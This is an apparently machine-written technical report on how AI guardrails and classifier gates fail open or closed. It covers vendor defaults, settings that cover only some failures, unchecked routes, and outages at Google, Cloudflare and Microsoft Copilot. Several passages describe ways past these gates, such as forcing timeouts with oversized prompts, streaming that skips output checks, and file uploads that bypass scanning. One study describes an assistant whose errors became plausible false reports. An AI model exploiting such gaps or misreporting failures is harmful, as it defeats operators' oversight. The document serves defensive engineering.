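| Filter allowed the reply | 200 | "stop" or "length" | Full reply | None |
| Filter gave no verdict | 200 | "length" in Microsoft's example | Full reply | Error object in an extra field |

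Status 200 is the web's standard code for success. The finish reason records why the text ended, for example because the model reached its length limit.

Suppose the developer of the accounts assistant wrote code for the first three rows. The program displays an error message after a 400, a refusal if the finish reason is "content_filter", and the reply in all other cases. It handles every verdict correctly, but if the filter goes down, it displays every reply unchecked and its log records only successes.

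Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object. A program that checks before displaying a reply can withhold the text, so in practice the gate fails closed. This is harder with streaming, because part of the reply may already be on the screen when the program finds the error.

The field's name can also cause mistakes. Microsoft's documentation called it "content_filter_result" in November 2025 but "content_filter_results" by April 2026. A program that looks for the wrong name finds no error, just as it would if the filter had worked. Checking for both names avoids the problem.

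Microsoft's documentation gives no rate for missing verdicts, but an operator can measure it by counting the error objects in its traffic. To test how its program handles a fault, the operator can feed the program a stored copy of the error reply and see what appears on the screen, since it can't shut down Microsoft's filter.

### The case for each default

OpenAI's Guardrails library, a separate product from the checks in its agent toolkit, also fails open by default. If a check cannot run, the library reports that the check was not triggered and the request continues, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. The TypeScript version has the same default. OpenAI calls this mode "fail-safe", although engineers often use that term for designs that stop when something breaks, such as train brakes. In "fail-secure" mode, the library raises an error instead.

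OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name. Unlike an outage, this fault doesn't end by itself. If a developer mistypes the name of the classifier's model, the gate passes every request from the first day, and its no-verdict rate is 100%. According to *Error handling*, from the software company Mend, the company's library also passes requests by default when a check fails, but it marks the failure in its results, which the application has to check for that mark.

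TrueFoundry's gateway passes requests from applications to models and can call gates on the way. Operators choose among three strategies. "Enforce" blocks a request when a gate fails to complete its check, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" lets the request through in that case, and "Audit" lets every request through and only logs violations. TrueFoundry calls the second strategy the safest default because the gate still blocks violations when it works, and an outage at the gate's provider doesn't take the application down.

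That argument is reasonable for random outages, but it doesn't cover failures that people cause on purpose. Penserai's *LLM Guardrails* makes this objection in the documentation for Acteon, a gateway that checks actions such as sending messages. An attacker who can make the checking model time out, for instance with an oversized prompt, gets past a gate that fails open. Penserai also argues that an operator who turns on a safety check expects it to stop anything it could not examine. Acteon used to fail open by default and now fails closed. Penserai still recommends failing open when a missed action would be worse than a security bypass, as with an advisory check on internal traffic.

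In terms of the cost rule, TrueFoundry emphasises the harm done by a wrong block, while Penserai emphasises that items without a verdict may be unusually likely to be harmful. Neither vendor gives figures for its customers' traffic, so we cannot tell from the documentation which default is better on average.

LiteLLM, another gateway, lets outside companies connect their own gates through a common interface. This interface fails closed by default because a guardrail is usually a security control, according to LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*. LiteLLM advises failing open only if availability matters more to the operator than security.

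Defaults differ even among gates connected to the same gateway. In LiteLLM, the gate described in *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* fails open by default, while the one described in *Vigil Guard* fails closed. The same value can also have opposite effects in different gates' settings. Setting "fail_open" to true makes the Gray Swan gate fail open, but setting "block_on_error" to true makes the gate from PromptGuard, another vendor that LiteLLM supports, fail closed. An operator who copies "true" from one configuration to the other therefore reverses the fallback.

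The fallback can also depend on which software calls a safety service. When TrueFoundry's gateway calls Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or Google Model Armor, the strategy chosen in the gateway decides what happens if the service does not answer. Palo Alto Networks' scanning service, AIRS, has at least two connectors. The one in LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* waits up to ten seconds by default and then blocks the request. An operator can change this fallback, but a configuration error always blocks, so a mistyped setting cannot silently disable the gate as it can in OpenAI's library. The other connector, a plugin for AI agents described in cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* on a developer's own site, also fails closed by default.

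The table compares the main products, including Microsoft's Agent Control Specification and AISIX, a gateway from the company API7. *Guardrail Behavior* describes how AISIX handles errors.

| Product | Default | Can the operator change it? | Failures covered | Signal left by a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure content filter, Microsoft | Open | No documented setting | Filter down or too slow | Error object in the reply |
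| Guardrails library, OpenAI | Open | Yes | Any check that cannot run | None described for the default mode |
| Guardrails library, Mend | Open | Yes | Any check that cannot run | Mark in the check's result |
| Gateway, TrueFoundry | Vendor recommends open | Yes | Timeouts, outages and other errors | Entry in the request trace |
| Generic interface, LiteLLM | Closed | Yes, with two settings | Depends on the setting | Critical log entry if the item passes |
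| AIRS plugin, cdot65 | Closed | Yes | API errors, timeouts and network faults | Block labelled "scan-failure" at some checkpoints |
| AISIX, *Guardrail Behavior* | Closed | Yes, except for some streamed replies | No answer, or content the gateway cannot read | Reason in the usage record if the item passes |
| Acteon, Penserai | Closed | Yes | Timeouts, HTTP errors, unreadable replies and rate limits | Separate error counter |
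| Agent Control Specification, Microsoft | Closed | No alternative described | Failures in policy, evidence or verdict processing | None described |

Acteon's error counter rises whether the gate fails open or closed, so a crash does not look like a successful detection. Penserai recommends alerting on errors before anything else, because the share of denied actions may stay flat or fall during an attack that forces timeouts. However, its suggested alert fires only above 0.1 errors a second, or six a minute. In an office that sends five messages a minute, every check could fail without triggering it, so such an office needs an alert on the share of checks that fail.

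### Settings that cover only some failures

A gate's fallback setting may apply to one kind of failure but not another. In LiteLLM's generic interface, "unreachable_fallback" covers only services that the interface cannot reach, while "fail_on_error" covers all errors. The table shows what happens to a request when an operator changes one of these settings to let requests through.

| What the gate returns | Both settings at default | Only the narrow setting open | Only the broad setting open |
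|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because of a timeout or lost connection | Stops | Passes | Passes |
| Status 503 (service unavailable) | Stops | Passes | Passes |
| Status 500 (internal error) | Stops | Stops | Passes |
| Unreadable reply | Stops | Stops | Passes |
| Valid verdict to block | Stops | Stops | Stops |

An operator might set the narrow setting to fail open so that the assistant keeps working during an outage. If the classifier's server becomes unreachable, requests pass, as intended. But if the server stays up and its program crashes on every request, returning status 500, the assistant stops working. A fault test that only shuts down the server would miss this second failure.

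A fail-open setting can also be too broad. A gate from the vendor NeuralTrust, when set to fail open, lets messages through after a timeout or any status other than 200, including 401, 403 and 429. Status 401 usually means the service has rejected the caller's login key, so if the key expires on a Friday evening, all of the weekend's messages pass unchecked. Status 429 means the caller has sent too many requests. If the service accepts 100 checks a minute and somebody sends 1,000 messages in one minute, about 900 pass unchecked. NeuralTrust advises operators who enable this setting to monitor the warning it writes.

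A check can also have two fallbacks. The vendor Fiddler connects its detectors to LiteLLM, and the request stops if LiteLLM cannot reach Fiddler's service. If the service is running but one of its detectors times out, a second setting applies, which by default lets the request through. An operator who configures only the gateway therefore has a check that still fails open when a detector times out.

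LiteLLM allows up to five retries before it applies any fallback, and each retry gets the full timeout. With a five-second timeout and five retries, a request could wait 30 seconds for a verdict and then still fail or go through unchecked.

In the AIRS plugin, failing closed has different effects at different checkpoints. The plugin replaces an outgoing message with an apology if the message's scan fails, and blocks a tool if the scan of the tool call fails. If the scan fails at the checkpoint that prepares the agent's context, the plugin stores a "block" result and warns the model to be extremely cautious. A later checkpoint uses this result to block sensitive tools and tools that write or edit files. The agent keeps running and can still use other tools unless another check stops them.

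The stored result can also distort an operator's statistics. It records a latency of zero and sets the "timeout" field to false, even if a timeout caused the failure. If half of all scans fail and a dashboard includes these records, the average latency falls by half during the outage.

In the plugin's "probabilistic" modes, a scan runs only if the model requests one. If the model doesn't request one, no scan can fail and the fallback never applies, so the plugin rejects any configuration that combines such a mode with failing closed.

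For some kinds of gate, AISIX has separate settings for requests and replies, so an operator can let requests through unchecked but hold back replies. AISIX also treats content it cannot read, such as a malformed tool result, as a failed check. It does this even in monitor mode, where a gate normally only records what it would have blocked. An operator who uses this mode as a harmless trial may therefore see some requests fail.

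Updates can change a fallback without any action by the operator. Version 0.11.0 of AISIX changed the default from open to closed for gates with no value set in the configuration file. Another change affected gates that search for keywords or personal data. The "fail_open" setting used to do nothing for these gates, so an operator may have left it on. After an upgrade, it lets through content that the gateway cannot read. Fault tests are therefore worth repeating after each update.

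### Routes that no setting covers

Failing closed protects an item only if the pipeline tries to check it. AISIX never checks its file routes, through which an application uploads files to a model provider or downloads them. A gate can block a list of salaries that an employee pastes into the chat, but if the assistant uploads the same list as a file, it leaves the gateway unchanged even if every gate fails closed.

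The usage record also doesn't show the gap, because the fields for guardrail results are empty and nothing marks the check as missing. AISIX's documentation advises operators to screen uploaded content before it reaches the gateway.

Smaller gaps depend on how the operator has attached a gate. AISIX can combine several models into a group and send each request to one of them. A gate attached to a single model runs when an application requests that model by name, but not when the application requests the group and AISIX routes the request to the same model. A gate that isn't attached to anything never runs. AISIX's dashboard labels it "Not attached", and the gateway logs one warning.

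Some content goes unchecked even on routes that the gates cover. AISIX does not normally check the reasoning a model writes before its answer, although earlier versions did on some routes. TrueFoundry's gateway removes system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) before it sends content to nearly all gates. It also skips every output check when a reply is streamed, so a developer who turns on streaming to make text appear sooner also turns off the output classifier.

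Users may find such gaps only by accident. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) described a content filter attached to the model behind an agent. Klymok tried to trigger every category and could see there was a problem because the agent replied each time to messages that should have been blocked. This is one user's report, and it doesn't distinguish a gap in coverage from a configuration mistake.

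An empty record of bypasses is weak evidence that a gate examined everything. AISIX normally records a bypass when an item passes because a check failed. For some gates, however, an operator can choose to release a streamed reply once it exceeds the gateway's buffer (262,144 bytes by default). AISIX then releases the text unchecked and records no bypass, because the operator chose this behaviour in a different setting. An operator needs a live probe for each route and content type to find such gaps.

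### The Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) tries to make coverage and error handling the same for every agent. It defines eight points at which a program can check an agent: at startup and shutdown, on input and output, and before and after each call to a model or tool. A configuration file lists the policies that apply at each point, and developers can use the same file with different agent frameworks.

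A check has four steps:

1. The host, which is the program that runs the agent, sends ACS a snapshot of the agent's current state.
2. ACS collects evidence from any classifiers or other services that the operator has configured.
3. A policy engine applies the rules to the snapshot and the evidence, and ACS returns a verdict to allow, warn, deny or escalate.
4. The host carries out the verdict.

Microsoft says ACS fails closed if policy, evidence or verdict processing fails. This includes failures other than a lost connection, such as when a classifier that supplies evidence fails while the policy engine still works. Failing closed in so many cases reduces availability. If a policy uses three classifiers that each independently fail to answer 0.1% of the time, ACS stops about 0.3% of the actions it would otherwise permit.

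Microsoft's Azure filter thus fails open by default, while its ACS fails closed. A plausible reason is that ACS guards actions, which may be impossible to undo, while the Azure filter mostly guards text. Microsoft does not make this comparison in its announcement.

ACS enforces nothing at points where the host does not call it or the operator has set no policy. In Microsoft's example, an e-mail agent must not write to outside recipients. Its configuration sets a policy only before tool calls, which is enough for that rule but leaves the other seven points unchecked. The host must also stop the action if its call to ACS fails. An error handler that treats the failure as "allow", like the one in Gemini CLI, would override the specification's fallback.

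The announcement's example uses a beta version of ACS, for which Microsoft reports no fault-injection results. Microsoft describes tests that compare verdicts across versions of ACS in different programming languages, but these check consistency when the software works and provide little evidence of how it behaves when a part fails.

### Kubernetes and Envoy

Engineers faced the same choice in older infrastructure. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of computers, can require approval from an outside service, called an admission webhook, before it creates or changes something. If the webhook times out or returns an error that Kubernetes does not recognise, a setting called "failurePolicy" determines whether the change goes ahead.

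By default, the earlier beta version of this interface ignored the failure after a 30-second timeout, while the current version, v1, rejects the change after 10 seconds. AISIX and Acteon later made the same switch from failing open to failing closed.

Failing closed can prevent a cluster from repairing itself. Suppose the webhook runs on the cluster it guards and all its copies crash. Kubernetes tries to start new copies, but must first get approval from the crashed webhook. The webhook doesn't respond, so Kubernetes rejects the new copies and the webhook stays down. Operators avoid this by exempting the components needed for recovery from the webhook's checks. Kubernetes also never runs webhooks on changes to the webhook configuration, so an administrator can always remove a broken one. A company that uses an AI agent to repair its systems could face the same problem if the agent's tool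 calls pass through the gate that has failed.

Envoy, a program that relays traffic between services, can ask an external authorization service about each request. By default it fails closed, rejecting the request with status 403 if it cannot reach the service or receives a server error. With the common gRPC protocol, the default timeout is 200 milliseconds, compared with 10 seconds in Kubernetes. Many short classifier verdicts would arrive within that limit, but a check as slow as ARBITER, which averages 664 milliseconds, would usually time out.

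If an operator sets Envoy to fail open, Envoy can add a header to each request that passes because the authorization check failed. The next service can then treat these unchecked requests more strictly. The accounts office could use such a signal to switch its output classifier's fallback when the input classifier is down.

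## Outages and silent failures in operation

A fallback setting like Envoy's helps only if the software that applies it is still running. In June 2025, a faulty check at Google crashed the program that ran it.

### Google's Service Control, June 2025

Requests to Google's cloud services pass through a program called Service Control, which checks whether the caller has permission and is within its quota (its allowed amount of use). Each region has its own copies of the program and its own policy database, but a policy change reaches every region within seconds. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

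On 29 May, Google began releasing code for a new quota check in Service Control, one region at a time. The gradual release was meant to expose faults early, but the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, someone made such a change, and the new policy record contained blank fields that the code could not handle. Service Control crashed in every region, then restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

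| Time since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause |
| About 25 minutes | A switch that disables the new check is ready |
| 40 minutes | The switch has reached every region, and the smaller ones are recovering |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public report |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The last large region, us-central1, recovers |

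The public report came late because Google's status page depended on the services that had failed. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google's cloud, so they had no alert of their own.

In us-central1, the restart caused a second overload. All the copies of Service Control read the policy database as they started, without the random waits that spread out retries. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at once and send some traffic to other databases. The original fault was resolved after 40 minutes, so the surge accounts for up to two hours of the region's 2-hour-40-minute outage. Restarting fifty copies of a classifier that all load their rules from one store risks the same problem.

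Google's remedy is to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that requests still go through when a check fails. Its engineers had done the same by hand when they bypassed the faulty quota check to end the outage, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. Isolation matters as much as failing open, because a program that has crashed cannot let requests through.

Failing open fits the cost rule for a quota check, because letting a few customers exceed their limits for an hour does far less harm than refusing everybody. Permission checks are different, since an unchecked request could read another company's files. Google's plan does not specify whether its permission checks will fail open too.

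Blocking everything also created a security risk. In *Google Cloud services experiencing issues impacting GCS products*, Google community manager matthewnichols (2025) warned users of Google's security products that they might have to reload almost three hours of data. Until they did, their monitoring could have had a gap.

External measurements suggest that some copies of Service Control failed without crashing. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports timeouts and server errors, as expected from crashes, but also responses denying permission. Spotify's requests received these denials throughout the outage. ThousandEyes infers that some copies read the blank fields as a denial. Google's report mentions only crashes, so this remains an inference from status codes. If it is right, the same bad record caused some copies to return no verdict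 and others to deny requests wrongly.

### Cloudflare's bot classifier, November 2025

Five months later, the same split appeared at Cloudflare, and this time the operator documented it. Cloudflare's bot classifier uses machine learning to score how likely a request is to have come from a person rather than a program. Website owners use the scores in their own rules, for example to block every request that scores below 30. The classifier depends on a file that lists its features (the traits it looks at), which Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes.

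In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) traces the fault to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. After the change, the query that builds the feature file returned duplicates, which pushed the file from its usual 60 or so features past a fixed limit of 200.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that receives each request and passes it on, to a new one. The new proxy crashed on the oversized file and returned server errors. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked low-scoring requests turned away large numbers of real users, while those who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

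Errors began affecting customers' traffic at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Finding the cause took about two hours. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. The pattern looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. Engineers replaced the file with an earlier one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

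The outage also disabled Turnstile, the check that Cloudflare uses on its own login page. Customers whose rules were blocking real users probably couldn't log in to turn those rules off unless they were already logged in. As with the Kubernetes webhooks, operators need a way to disable a gate without going through it.

### When a false verdict replaces a missing one

The new proxy's errors were easy to count, and any monitor that tracks server errors shows a jump. An error also signals to the caller that no verdict was returned, which can trigger a fallback or a circuit breaker.

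A score of zero triggers none of this, because it has the right format and arrives on time. A rule that blocks scores below 30 works the same whether the model computed the zero or failed to compute anything. The log records an ordinary block, and the no-verdict rate stays at zero. On a dashboard, the fault looks like a wave of automated traffic that the gate is stopping.

Cloudflare's wrong bot scores led websites to block real users, who had reason to complain. If the old proxy had assigned the highest score instead, every bot would have passed and the websites would have seemed to work normally.

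The accounts office's input classifier shows how large this difference can be. With the error rates assumed earlier, it blocks about 179 of 10,000 messages, or 1.8%. If it gets stuck on "block", three blocks in a row are strong evidence of a fault, because a working classifier would produce them less than once in 100,000 sets of three messages (assuming that nobody is resending a blocked message). If it gets stuck on "allow", the only sign is an absence of blocks. A working classifier has a 1% chance of allowing 255 messages in a row, so an operator who wants that level of confidence must wait for that many, which takes 51 minutes at five messages a minute.

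Live probes shorten the time it takes to detect a failure, but harmless probes matter as much as harmful ones, because a harmful probe alone would have shown Cloudflare's old proxy as healthy.

### The last valid configuration first

Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic. While strengthening protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability, its engineers turned off an internal tool for testing firewall rules, using a switch built to disable misbehaving rules quickly (Cloudflare, 2025). Nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before, and the old proxy failed when it tried to read the result of the rule it had just skipped. The error had been in the code for years. Emergency switches therefore need fault testing as much as the gates do.

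After this outage, Cloudflare promised to replace "hard-fail logic" that it said it had applied wrongly. Software that read a corrupt configuration file would instead return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

Under the finished policy, published in May in Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), systems first try to fail stale by using a valid old configuration. If they have none, they fail open or closed. Engineers decide which in advance for each particular failure, based on whether reduced protection is better than no service. Cloudflare gives its choice for only one product, the bot classifier, which would fail open.

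Failing stale would have worked well in the November fault. The old file still described nearly all known bots, so three hours without updates would have affected only the detection of the newest ones. Old data causes more harm in other gates. If a company dismisses an employee at noon and the permission file fails to update, the employee keeps their access.

This fallback also works only if the system detects that the new file is bad. The November file exceeded a size limit, but if the duplicates had brought it to only 150 features, it would have loaded and the classifier would have run on faulty input without triggering the fallback. Cloudflare now releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them if the network's health worsens, which may catch some of these cases. But a gate that blocks too little produces no errors, so the health measures would have to include the gate's verdicts.

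### Confidential e-mails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In early 2026, a gate in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search a company's e-mails and documents, let through confidential items it should have blocked. A company can label items as confidential and set a policy that keeps the assistant from using them. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that the policy failed for labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders because of what Microsoft called a code issue. Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement added to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*.

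Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft's customer advisory is dated 3 February. A fix was rolling out by 10 February, so the fault lasted at least 20 days. It lasted at least 30 days for some customers, because the fix had reached only the majority of affected environments by 20 February, according to TechInformed (2026). The public notices omit when the defect began, how many companies it affected and how many e-mails the assistant processed.

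The Office365ITPros author, a specialist whose own organisation was affected, learned of the fault only from a reader's comment, by which time the fix had arrived. To check the fix, the author sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft could have found the fault within a day of its appearance by running this test daily in every mail folder as a live probe. The author makes a similar point, noting that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items.

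The harm was probably limited. According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft maintains that nobody received information they were not already entitled to see, and the affected e-mails were the users' own. Still, companies had applied the policy to keep this material away from the assistant altogether.

The incident is good evidence that a gate can let content through for weeks while the product appears to work. It is weaker evidence of failing open, because a "code issue" could mean that the check never ran on those two folders, that it returned the wrong verdict, or that it failed and the software ignored the failure.

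### Two catalogues of failures

Single incidents do not show which kinds of failure are common. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) collected failures in gateways that connect applications to several language models. They searched the public bug trackers of three gateways and added faults from their own stress tests. Each entry needed a specific description, a permanent public source and a fully explained mechanism. Of the dozens of candidates from the trackers, three met these criteria, all from LiteLLM. The stress tests added two more entries.

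Pandey and Singh call a failure loud if ordinary monitoring detects it, and silent if the system reports success while the content is wrong. Three entries are loud:

- a health check that freezes all other requests while it queries a database
- a counter of active requests that never goes down after certain errors
- the overload from synchronised retries.

Two failures are silent. In one, which earlier work by the same authors also described, conversations get mixed together in a shared store. In the other, a fault gives several tool calls the same number. The application then joins their arguments into one unreadable string, and the error appears only on the next turn.

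The counter fault could disable a safety gate. Suppose a gateway allows 100 requests at a time to a classifier, and one request in 1,000 ends in an error that leaves the counter one too high. After 100,000 requests, or about 42 minutes at 40 a second, the gateway rejects every further check with status 429. A gate like NeuralTrust's, if set to fail open, would then let messages through unchecked, and this failure would be silent even though the gateway was returning errors.

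Pandey and Singh conclude that silent failures are the most severe, but two entries are too few to support this, and the paper does not measure severity. They also explain that bug trackers overrepresent loud failures, so the count of three to two does not indicate how often each kind occurs. The catalogue is more useful as a list of faults to inject.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, closely follows one system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its results to one user. Wu wrote up all 22 resolved incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system had failed while all automatic indicators showed success.

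| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The production computer behaved unlike the development one | 1 | A malformed character stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
| The code made a false assumption about its surroundings | 4 | A component could not find a file and ran unfiltered for five days |
| The software suppressed an error or removed its cause | 5 | 67 checks ran empty code and passed |
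| False but plausible text replaced an error | 4 | Error messages became a report on a "crisis" at Hugging Face |
| Somebody omitted a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days while blocked tools reported nothing unusual |

The silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of them. Reading the output is less likely to reveal a failed safety gate, because the assistant looks normal until something harmful gets through.

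Two of Wu's cases closely resemble failures of an AI gate. In one, the 67 empty checks, about 8% of the system's 827, had passed for months because the program looked for their code in the wrong field. Wu found them after deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that the new check for it did not react. In the other, an automatic edit introduced the same error into eight scripts. In all eight, a guard that failed open caught the error and skipped the new validation step, while every test passed.

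Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's audit would have fully prevented none of them. This is less surprising than it appears, because the collection includes only incidents that the automatic indicators missed, and so excludes any that a working audit would have prevented. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15, but Wu designed them with those incidents in mind. Wu and an AI model, which helped build the system and drafted the paper, classified the incidents without an independent reviewer. The study shows convincingly how silent failures arise and how long they can last, but not how common they are elsewhere.

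### What reaches the public record

The four operational incidents differ most in how people found out about them.

| Incident | Main effect | First sign | Time to main recovery or first fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | Blocked | Engineers investigating within 2 minutes | 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Blocked | Automated test within 3 minutes | About 3 hours |
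| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Blocked | Automated alerts within 3 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, early 2026 | Let content through | Customer reports, after an unknown time | At least 20 days |

Outages of this size are impossible to hide, so the operator has a strong reason to explain them. When a gate lets through content it should have blocked, the failure becomes public only if somebody notices it, reports it and persuades the operator that the gate failed. If gates failed 100 times in each direction, and 90% of the blocking failures but only 5% of the others became public, readers would find 90 reports of blocking and five of passing. They might conclude that gates nearly always fail by blocking. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

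The bias also appears within a single report. Most of Prince's account concerns the errors, but a table of affected products includes two sentences on a partial failure of Cloudflare's e-mail security service. The service lost access to a source of information about senders, so it detected spam less accurately, and some checks for newly registered domains did not trigger. Mail was still delivered, and Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers.

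Incident reports explain how failures happen better than they measure their extent. Google's account shows that a region-by-region rollout can miss a fault in code that doesn't run during the rollout, and Cloudflare's shows that two versions of one program can fail in opposite ways on the same file. Neither company reports how many requests went unchecked or received a false verdict. Cloudflare's figures for the length of its outage also differ. Prince's timeline gives about three hours from the first errors to the main recovery, while a later company post gives about two hours and ten minutes.

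These cases also provide little evidence about gates on a model's output, because Service Control checks permissions and quotas, the bot classifier examines web traffic, and the Copilot policy governs what a model may read. Detailed public reports of output classifier failures are hard to find. The closest is Cloudflare's October 2026 notice about its detection of unsafe topics.

### Availability and severe harm

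Google and Cloudflare moved towards failing open after outages that blocked legitimate traffic. This is reasonable for quotas and bot scores, because the harm from an unchecked request is usually small and other protections remain.

A classifier that stops a model from helping someone build a weapon guards against far worse harm, but requests for such help are far rarer. Suppose a service receives a million requests an hour, one of them dangerous, and its classifier fails for three hours. Failing open would let three dangerous requests through, while failing closed would block about three million harmless ones. If each wrong block costs £2, as in the accounts office, failing closed is cheaper only when a dangerous answer causes more than £2 million of harm on average. If one dangerous answer in 10,000 led to an attack that cost £1 billion, the average would be £100,000, and the service should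 fail open.

That result depends on dangerous requests arriving at random. When an outage is public, everyone can see that the gate may be down, and somebody who has been refused before can try again. If dangerous requests become a hundred times as frequent during the outage, the threshold falls to about £20,000 and the service should fail closed. The £2 is also high for casual chat, where a wrong block may cost only a few pence, but an assistant in a hospital may cause serious harm by not answering.

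Cloudflare's first step suits AI classifiers better than its second. After a faulty update, yesterday's version of a weapons classifier would still recognise most of the requests it should stop, and using it has little downside. An older version doesn't help when the servers that run the classifier are down. In that case, the operator needs a backup on separate hardware or a way to refuse only the riskiest requests, such as a fixed list of terms.

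The operators may prefer availability because of which failures they notice. When an outage blocks customers, the customers complain and the operators promise to block less next time. A gate that silently lets harmful content through creates no such pressure, so operators who learn only from visible incidents will tend to adjust their fallbacks towards failing open.
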